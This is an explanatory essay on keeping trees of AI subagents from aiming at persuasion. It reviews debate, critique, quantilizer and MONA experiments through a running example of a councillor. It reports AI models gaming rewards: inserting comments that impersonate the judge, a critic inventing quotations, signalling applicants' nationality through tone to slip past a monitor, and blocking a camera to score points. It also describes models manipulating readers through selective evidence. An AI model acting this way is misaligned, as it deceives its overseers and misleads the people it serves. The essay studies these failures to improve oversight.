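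The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a mistaken general belief about each topic. Its accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% after a debate, but rose from 11% to 21% after advice from a single adviser. One possible reason is that a debate always includes an argument for what the judge already believes. The model may also just have been following its instructions, which were to answer from the assigned perspective but change its mind if the reasons were good enough.

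When groups of human readers voted after a debate, with more confident readers' votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain from debate, and discussion among copies of one model could favour the wrong answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. With different models and personas on the panel, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. An amplification tree consists of copies of one model, so its nodes would be more like the Sonnet 4 panels.

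Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models get stronger. They gave each model Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If the judge has rating J and the debaters have rating D, the judge's expected chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − J) ÷ 400))

A judge succeeds 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. On the TruthfulQA question set, models with greater general capability were better judges but were no harder to judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected the debater result because each debater faces an opponent. Two other question sets showed similar patterns, but performance on a fourth mostly didn't change with capability.

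They then used the ratings to estimate how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability, using intermediate models where that helped. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, including one about finding hidden backdoors in computer code. The success rate falls further as the overseen model gets stronger. The estimate for debate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

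### Training debaters to win

Most of these debaters were following instructions. Training debaters makes the judge's task harder, because it rewards whatever arguments win. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. They also trained the judge to give well-calibrated probabilities, so that it wouldn't simply believe whoever was speaking. In his talk, Michael said that the judge became more accurate as the debaters became stronger, and that debate was the only method they tried that had a significant positive result.

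In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without debate, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

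Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, Bob, who earned whatever reward Alice lost. Alice no longer learned to impersonate the judge, and her accuracy stayed close to its peak of about 75%. The peak without Bob was 73%, and training directly on the correct answers reached 77%. Preventing the collapse in accuracy is probably more useful than raising the peak slightly, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

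When Bob could write as much as he liked, he won almost every time, because the judge preferred long critiques. Limiting him to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. With an even weaker judge, he invented quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a final reply recovered most of the accuracy she lost with the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

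In one version, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. Late in training, he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob told to attack. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to solve the problems anyway. The reward overrode the instructions in both cases, so telling nodes to be honest isn't reliable in a tree that trains them on approval.

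Bob also struggled to convey the truth even when he knew it. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train him as a judge, he learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the original judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

Another of their experiments, run without a critic, is relevant to the tree that keeps the most compelling of ten drafts. They showed the judge two of Alice's solutions together instead of one. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

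### Judging one step at a time

In a large tree, it's possible that no one reads the whole argument. William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, a research group that studied how people can divide thinking into small parts, tested judges who each saw only one step (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

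The judges hadn't read the review. Some estimated whether the main claim was true if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated whether a single subclaim was true given its quotations. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 they saw the subclaims as well.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
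|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought chose how to combine their estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth. At depth 2, the chosen rule relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. A less extreme rule gave an accuracy of 59%. Ought also said the results didn't show whether depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

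Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for longer arguments to succeed. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sound argument passes 66% of the time with four steps and 12% of the time with 20. In this experiment, the method rejected more than half of the true claims even at depth 2.

Nine false claims passed under the less extreme rule. An important cause in eight of them was that the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the spread of its artistic view of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and there was no quotation in the review that directly exposed the gap.

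The councillor's argument about five cities has a similar gap. Ought's judges missed such gaps even though each considered only a small part of the argument, so dividing an argument isn't enough to make people ask what is missing. Ought proposed letting the second expert object in their own words, but didn't test this.

Later experiments with language models give little reason for reassurance. Kenton and colleagues had Alice write her solution in short numbered steps, without a critic. Her accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps and then fell rapidly, perhaps because the format interfered with the model's mathematics. A single judge read the whole solution, so the experiment didn't test judges who each see only one step. The 2026 experiment, in which delegating subtasks failed to detect deception, is a closer comparison.

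Other designs avoid dividing the argument among many judges. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes critiques of critiques, which follow one line of objection, so nobody has to solve every part of the problem. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates in which the judge reads the entire exchange and doesn't have to focus on one disputed step. The designers expected this format to be less brittle, but thought some questions might become impossible to settle or take an extreme amount of effort.

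### A right answer for a bad reason

Nearly all these experiments count a judgement as successful if the judge chooses the right answer. By that measure, a councillor who correctly supports a congestion charge because of evidence from five hand-picked cities has judged well. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an exchange can confirm a true claim while leaving the overseer with a strategically chosen interpretation of the evidence that may affect their next decision. None of the experiments measured whether judges accepted an argument for reasons that supported it.

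The arguments were also short, and the researchers could look up the answers to the questions. The results therefore give little evidence of how well these methods would work on obfuscated arguments with a thousand steps, or on questions such as whether a town should have a congestion charge. Nobody has tested whether a critic can protect a real reader from an argument that a tree of subagents chose from hundreds of honest drafts because it suited that reader.

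## Can the tree be kept from aiming at persuasion?

A critic reviews an argument only after the tree has written it, and the tree may already have chosen it from hundreds for its effect on the reader. Several proposals try to prevent this by changing what the nodes ask, how widely they search, or what their training rewards. Another leaves the search unchanged but gives the reader an account of how the tree chose its argument.

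### Asking a different question

Christiano proposed a fix for the two-question example, in which one node describes the user's values and another works out the best behaviour according to that description. In the thread below *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he recommended that the root instead ask, "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" Dai had assumed it would be enough for the description to include its uncertainty. Christiano replied that the answering node also has to know that the values are supposed to be the user's, because otherwise it can't tell what would count as learning more about them.

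In a more everyday example, he said a node should ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast together with its pros and cons, rather than for the fastest way alone. The node that answers should work out the pros and cons while it devises the method. If one node finds the fastest method and another lists the drawbacks afterwards, the search has already thrown out slower methods that had none. If the root then keeps searching until no node reports a drawback, it selects for drawbacks that are hard to find.

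Under this rule, the councillor's four questions might become:

1. What does she probably want from "a convincing case", and how could that guess be wrong?
2. Which arguments exist for a congestion charge, and what is wrong with each?
3. How well does each one support the charge, and where might she misjudge it?
4. Given all this, what should we send her?

The first node says that she probably wants good reasons for a vote she can defend, but may have already decided and want a speech. The second reports the five-city comparison and the cities where traffic gradually returned, because its job now includes looking for flaws. The nodes answering the third question give the traffic forecast a 6, the economic argument a 5 and the comparison a 4, and add that she distrusts models and overrates comparisons. The last node suggests leading with the forecast, giving the results from every city, and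 asking her whether she wants advice or a speech.

The tree still describes her habits, but now it uses the description to warn her. She will probably find the result less convincing, since she would have given the comparison an 8 and gives the forecast only a 5. That is a drawback if the charge is a good idea.

Asking about drawbacks also makes the tree larger. Christiano expected a corrigible tree to need more nodes for the same performance, though he hoped the trained model would carry little extra burden. If every node asks ten subquestions, a tree with six levels below the root has a million nodes at the bottom. Adding one question about drawbacks per node raises that to 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. Adding one for each of the ten subquestions raises it to 20⁶, or 64 million.

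The bigger difficulty is that nobody has stated the rule precisely. Christiano said a node planning backwards from a goal should notice when a step is bad, such as making sure a meddlesome human can't stop it. A node would probably also notice "use the five cities, because she won't ask how we chose them", but it could easily miss "use the five cities, because they make the clearest example". Dai told him that one more sentence about what the tree should do instead would have prevented the original misunderstanding. Christiano answered that he couldn't write that sentence well because he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible. He thought carrying the desire to be corrigible through every step looked doable, but he wasn't sure.

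Another participant tried to write the rule as a formula that added the user's expected rating of an answer to ratings for corrigibility and safety. In a sum, a high rating on one measure can make up for a low rating on another. Suppose the one-sided pages have an expected rating of 8 from the councillor and get 5 for corrigibility, while a frank report gets 5 and 7. If their safety ratings are equal, the one-sided pages win by 13 to 12.

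Training can undo good wording too, as it undid the researchers' instructions in the 2026 experiments on debate training.

### Is "clear" another word for "convincing"?

If the root is not allowed to ask for the most convincing argument, it could ask for the clearest or most helpful one. This changes little if the tree learns from readers' ratings what counts as clear. An argument that cites only five cities where traffic fell is simpler than one that covers twenty with mixed results, so the councillor might well give the selective version a 9 for clarity and the complete one a 6.

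The tree could measure clarity without asking for her opinion. A node could show the pages to a test reader, ask ten factual questions and count the right answers. The questions would have to come from everything the tree found out, because the selective version would do very well on questions drawn only from its pages. Its reader couldn't answer a question about how many of the twenty cities had kept their reduction in traffic, for example. But some node has to think of that question, and a node with the councillor's blind spot wouldn't.

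### Comparing fewer arguments

A limit on the number of drafts works regardless of what the nodes are aiming at. The table again uses the reviewer who catches 95% of flawed arguments. The last column assumes that the conclusion is true and that one draft in ten is sound.

| Drafts | Chance that a flawed argument gets past her, if the conclusion is false | Chance that the drafts include a sound one, if it is true |
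|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% |

Cutting the search from a hundred drafts to three makes her judgement useful again, but the tree will then often miss the sound argument. Fewer sound arguments are missed this way if the drafts are all alike, as those of heavily trained commercial models may be.

An intermediate number can also be best. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens as a system selects harder on an imperfect measure. If very good arguments are more common than very large errors in the measure, more selection keeps helping. As large errors become more common, extra selection stops helping and eventually does harm.

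Suppose ordinary drafts deserve a score from 0 to 6, with every value equally likely, and the councillor scores them correctly. One draft in fifty hits her blind spot. Such a draft deserves a 2, but she gives it an 8, so it beats every ordinary draft. The tree returns the draft she would score highest.

| Drafts | Chance that at least one hits her blind spot | Average support the winner really gives |
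|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.0 |
| 8 | 15% | 4.8 |
| 30 | 45% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 87% | 2.5 |

Eight drafts is the best number here, and a hundred is worse than one. But if only one draft in 500 hit her blind spot, the best number would be 27. Designers who don't know her weaknesses can't tell which case applies.

### Drawing at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to search widely without always taking the winner. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the danger with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the options and then picks at random from a fixed share at the top. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls this share q. If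 D(a) is the chance that an ordinary draft turns out to be a, and Q(a) is the chance that the quantilizer picks it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

With q at 0.1, no argument becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before the ranking. In the example with a hundred drafts, about two hit the councillor's blind spot and rank at the top. A draw from the top ten picks one of them about 20% of the time, ten times the original 2%. The average real support is about 5.0, slightly better than with the ideal number of drafts, and it stays close to that however many drafts the tree writes.

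The 95% reviewer gets less protection. If the conclusion is false, she accepts 5% of the drafts, so she accepts a random draw from the top tenth half the time and one from the top half 10% of the time. The designers must also set in advance what share of the drafts the tree draws from. If the tree instead drew at random from all the drafts she would accept, she would accept every draw, even when the conclusion is false and all of those drafts are flawed.

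Carey shows that the guarantee holds when the score may overrate an option by any amount but can underrate it only by a limited amount. This condition fits persuasion, because a manipulative argument is one that the reader overrates. If the score can also underrate options without limit, only plain imitation of the ordinary examples has a guarantee.

In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers always beat a system that maximised the flawed score. In one task, the maximising system controlled a hopping robot and earned reward for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. Quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation on the robot task, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

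*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the share to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the councillor's case, drawing from the top 10% hits her blind spot a fifth of the time, and drawing from the top 2% nearly every time.

*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the agents it builds into quantilizers. The root of a tree might draw at random from its candidates while each node below sends up the single most convincing one. Even if every node draws at random, the increases in the share of blind-spot drafts can compound. One draw from the top tenth can raise that share from 2% to 20%, and a second draw from the results can raise it to 100%. Because no single node can see how much selection the whole tree does, the designers would have to limit the total.

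One participant in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, said that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem. A tree can avoid this problem as long as it writes out the drafts and ranks them, but distilling the tree brings the problem back.

### Copying people or pleasing them

Besides limiting search while the tree runs, designers can change what the model learns from. In imitative amplification, the model learns to write what a human with copies of it would have written, and nobody rates the result. Hubinger sees it as an advantage that the tree this training approaches in the limit consists entirely of people, because all the optimisation should then come from them, and designers can influence what those people do.

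A model trained on approval can gain by fooling the person who approves. Hubinger warns that it might produce ideas that sound convincing but are bad, and that training on approval will look better than it is if the ideas take a long time to fail. With a congestion charge, for example, nobody learns for years whether traffic stays down. He adds that such a model may be more likely to hide facts from the people who inspect it. But people often recognise good ideas they couldn't have had themselves, so a model trained on approval might find a sound argument that nobody in the tree would have written. Training on imitation gives up that possibility.

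Imitation can still lead to persuasion, even if the nodes ask better questions than the original four. In a discussion of AI systems that only answer questions, one participant described a self-fulfilling answer. The model answers every subquestion with a convincing argument for passing on the same argument. The human then passes it on, so the model has predicted the human's answer perfectly. Hubinger mentions a milder version, in which a model whose objective includes later questions simplifies its answers to make the human easier to predict.

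Ordinary training makes the tree less likely to aim at persuasion than one might expect. Developers usually collect the answers first and then select the model that best predicts them, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing the answers. But if a self-fulfilling answer got into the data, later rounds of training would teach the model to repeat it.

### Approving the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for supervising how a system works rather than how well its results turn out. In its example, a person wonders whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each was a randomised trial and whether its participants were similar. It discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. A similar process for the councillor would list every city with a charge, discard those where nobody measured traffic before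 and after, and summarise the rest. Cities with unfavourable results would stay in, because no approved step removes cities for that reason.

Ought calls this "safety by construction", since the system has no measure of outcomes to game. Developers are especially tempted to train on outcomes when the task is persuasion. Ought lists persuading people in short conversations among the tasks for which developers can easily gather data, whereas the effects of a policy may take decades to appear.

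That convenience creates pressure to abandon the process. Ought admits that developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together for that measure. The parts then stop doing the jobs they were built for. If developers tuned the councillor's tree on readers' reactions, the node that lists cities could learn to list the flattering ones. A commenter on the forum copy of Ought's post thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome.

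Recent work on mathematical reasoning somewhat supports this doubt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes rewards for individual steps as more informative than rewards for final answers, but harder to collect and easier to exploit if badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that step rewards come from a trained model, which may be biased, while a trustworthy program can check a final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that feedback on steps can lead to needlessly long reasoning. However, no program can check whether a councillor should vote for a charge, so her own verdict would have to serve as the outcome, and that is also easy to exploit.

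### One step at a time

Rating each step doesn't stop a system from planning across steps. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 1.0 for correct tests, plus the share of them that its program passes. The program passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough, for a total of 1.6, and all of them if they are correct but trivial, for a total of 2.0. Training on the total teaches the AI to write trivial tests, although nobody approved of that.

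Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied a task of this kind at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action at step i that maximises

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises only

immediate reward + approval

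where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The system can still do things that pay off in the long run, but it learns them only if the overseer can see beforehand why they would.

In the programming task, ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than training with MONA, but it produced programs that did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

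In a second task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, a Welsh woman and an English woman both reported income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. In its summaries, the model praised the Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" but stressed how little money the English applicant had left. The choice of emphasis conveyed the message, much as the choice of cities did for the councillor. With MONA, the model scored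 about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third task was a simple game in which an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

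The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the copy's success as the approval, and the model in training learned to signal nationality to the copy. Rating a tree's draft by whether the councillor, or a simulation of her, is convinced would repeat this mistake. Somebody would instead have to judge beforehand whether the draft is a good way to inform her.

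Even then, MONA leaves the councillor's main problem unsolved, because it deals only with exploits that take more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't stop flattery within a single reply, and her two pages are a single reply. The system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a rater think that an action will turn out well. If the rater shares the councillor's blind spot, the rating is again s + e, the real support plus the reader's error, and training rewards both equally. Letting the system explain its action before the rating makes such manipulation more likely. MONA would help more against a longer plan, such as showing her an article on Monday that makes her doubt traffic models, then presenting the five cities on Thursday.

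Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The judges in Ought's 2020 experiment saw only one step at a time and still overlooked missing evidence, so small steps may not be enough.

The method also rules out good strategies that the overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method unnecessary for today's systems and recommend better monitoring first.

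### Telling the reader how the tree chose

A separate subtree could examine the finished argument and report how many arguments the tree compared, how it ranked them, what it left out and what the best objection is. The councillor would see a note below her five cities stating that the tree had looked at twenty, that traffic gradually returned in twelve, and that the tree had picked this argument because it predicted she would like it. Knowing that the tree had looked at twenty cities, she could correct for the filter, as in the earlier arithmetic. The note would also cover the ranking, which an opposing debater might not know about.

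The note can help only if she uses it. In the experiment with detective stories, readers who could tell which side had used a manipulative tactic agreed with that side less often than other readers did. This is mildly encouraging, though those readers may have been more careful to begin with.

The subtree should report to her directly. If its note passes through a root that is still aimed at convincing her, the root can request ten versions and keep the most reassuring one.

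It is also hard to train a system to write such notes about its own work. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers rewarding an AI for the overseer's rating of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose the five-city pages get an 8 without an explanation and a 4 with one. If a good explanation is worth 2 points, the AI does better to leave it out, by 8 to 6. If it is worth 5, the AI includes it and gets 9. But then the weak argument scores higher than a sound one that is rated 6 and earns only 1 point for its explanation, for a total of 7, because the sound one has less to explain.

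After distillation, a note giving the number of drafts considered can be accurate but useless, because the trained model may have considered only one. The note would also have to describe the selection during training.

### What the checker has to know

The checking subtree can report only what it finds out. Researchers call this the problem of informed oversight. Arbital's reference entry *Informed oversight* explains that an agent that maximises a reward you control can be hard to oversee, even if you are smarter than the agent. Your rating has to be an efficient estimate from the agent's point of view, which means roughly that the agent can't predict where you will rate its work too highly.

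Plagiarism is a simple example. Even a brilliant critic will overrate a copied painting if she has never seen the original, and the copyist knows this. Similarly, a checking subtree with a million nodes might have no information about the cities where traffic gradually returned, because they came up in a branch about road maintenance. A drafting node that has this information can predict that leaving it out will get a higher reward than it should.

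A LessWrong entry, also called *informed oversight*, suggests showing the overseer the agent's thinking as well as its action. The overseer then has to understand how the agent thinks. Amplification has an advantage here, because a tree's thinking consists of messages that people can read. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano described storing the system's facts and models as large trees of messages. Training compresses these trees, and an overseer can unpack them again. Dai said he didn't understand how the system would stay comprehensible through distillation.

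Christiano requires the overseer to know the facts the system knows, but not to understand everything about it. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and probably knows nothing that you don't, even though you would find it much harder to work out the line by hand. Still, in *Prize for probable problems*, he listed the possibility that informed oversight is impossible even if amplification works quite well.

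In the councillor's case, a checker could at least look up the missing cities. A phrase that reassures her for reasons nobody has worked out would be harder to spot, because the model may have picked it up as a habit and have no fact about her to disclose.

### Manipulation that nobody rewards

Several of these defences work by removing the system's incentive to manipulate. In the discussion of question-answering systems, Christiano objected to this style of argument, which infers that a model won't produce manipulative actions because they don't help it get a high reward. He wanted an argument that training will find a model with the desired property. Training selects models by how well they perform, so it doesn't distinguish between models that earn the same reward but have different motives.

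Suppose a rater scores drafts for accuracy and readability, and nobody measures how convincing they are. When a draft omits the unfavourable cities, she notices 5% of the time and takes off 3 points, an average loss of 0.15. The omission also makes the draft shorter, which earns 0.2 points every time, so training will slowly favour drafts that leave those cities out. The model needn't want to mislead the councillor, or even represent that its drafts do.

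Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this objection. MONA removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but a model may still manipulate people because of a tendency it acquired elsewhere.

An accident in their loan experiment shows that incentives don't always predict behaviour. In one run they mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model earned more for mentioning an applicant's nationality openly. The model still didn't mention nationality, and kept signalling it through the tone of the summaries. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely produced the behaviour that would have earned more reward.
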